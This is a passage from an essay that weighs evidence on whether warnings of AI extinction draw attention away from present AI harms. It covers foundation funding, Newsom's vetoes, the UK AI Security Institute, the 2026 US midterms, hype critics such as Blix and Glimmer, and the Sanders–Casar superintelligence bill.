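There is less evidence about institutions. Häggström describes a 2023 study by Erich Grunewald of what happened to work on present harms after that spring's two public statements about AI risk. Interest held steady or grew on several measures, including internet searches and funding for AI ethics organisations. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI that serves the public interest, with much of the emphasis on rights, democracy and workers.

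If attention were simply a fixed pool, interest in AI ethics should have fallen as talk of extinction spread, but it grew. However, ChatGPT had just raised interest in AI generally, so interest in ethics might have grown even more without the talk of extinction. To settle this, a researcher would need to compare two similar countries or foundations, only one of which had heard the warnings.

Lawmaking shows a similar pattern. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about deepfakes and other present problems, then vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent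 cultural imposition*.

The British AI Security Institute is a better example for the critics. Phillips notes that it has shifted from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An official body therefore did drop a present harm while keeping catastrophic risks. But the government gave national security and crime as its reasons, and hacking is also a present harm.

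### The 2026 campaign

*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), found that candidates of both parties in the American midterm elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The elections came two months after Jacob Coxon's warning had put extinction on nearly every television channel. If such warnings crowd out present harms, candidates should have had little to say about these other AI issues.

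In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did most to make people want to act, and messages about extinction did least. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't easily see themselves in a story about the end of the world. If so, voters will pay less attention to extinction than to other issues, however many people read about it.

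The campaign is only a rough check, because nobody knows what candidates would have talked about if Coxon had kept quiet, and AI companies and their critics both spent heavily to influence them. Campaign speeches also don't always lead to laws. The present harms that got attention in the campaign affect many voters. Few candidates can win an election by promising to prevent false arrests like those of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, and such cases may have lost attention to electricity bills as much as to warnings of extinction.

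### Critics who think accuracy is the wrong test

Some critics would say that this evidence doesn't address the main problem. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, argue that hype is harmful because of what it does for the industry, whether or not it describes AI correctly. They call the result "entrenchment", in which power and money collect in a few companies, AI spreads quickly into every sector, and the public loses its say over where the technology is going. They think people should challenge the standing of those who spread hype and organise to pursue other plans for AI, instead of relying on the usual remedy of teaching people what AI can and can't do.

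The proofs and forecasts of 2026 can't refute this argument, because if AI is as powerful as the companies say, it may entrench them faster. But people who want to resist a company still need to know what its product can do. A union negotiating over layoffs should make different demands depending on whether the software can do its members' jobs or the employer is bluffing.

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer reach a similar conclusion in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't, and describe cases where AI's failures help the people who deploy it. For example, the US State Department has used AI to search social media for foreign students whose visas it might cancel. If the software flags the wrong people, more students lose their visas, and everyone else learns to keep quiet because nobody can tell who will be next. Showing that the software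 is inaccurate won't embarrass an official who wants that result.

Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about wages. Claims that AI will replace workers are advertising to investors, but they also threaten workers, which can hold down pay even if nobody is ever replaced. Blix and Glimmer expect AI to do to many professions what IKEA did to furniture, by providing somewhat worse work at a much lower price.

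This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that mocking chatbots will protect jobs, but a less convincing reason to stop checking the claims. A threat of replacement frightens workers only while they believe it, so evidence that a tool doesn't work gives them back some bargaining power. And if AI can do the work well, the IKEA comparison is too comforting, because customers will have little reason to pay a person.

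Phillips, who shares much of these critics' politics, thinks the left should accept that both the hype and the danger are real. He understands why people who remember cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse are suspicious when Silicon Valley makes another enormous claim. But he argues that people can see that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the critics allow without finding extinction especially plausible. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked how AI would kill everyone. Phillips doesn't need a complete answer to make his case, since a successful attack on the banking system would be a disaster even if everyone survived it.

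The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban superintelligence follows similar reasoning. It would also pause other advanced AI research until the United States had strict new safety rules, and direct the government to seek international treaties, which Phillips compares to those on nuclear and biological weapons. Sanders and Casar take the companies' most alarming claims seriously and propose to take away the companies' freedom to act on them. That is close to the public control Chowdhary and colleagues want, but many critics of hype reject the claims on which the bill is based.

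The bill could also provide some of the missing evidence about legislation. WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda in 2027. If members argue about superintelligence and pass nothing on face recognition or automated hiring, the distraction claim will look much stronger. If they write safety rules that also cover those systems, the rules will be the best example so far of Häggström's second possibility.
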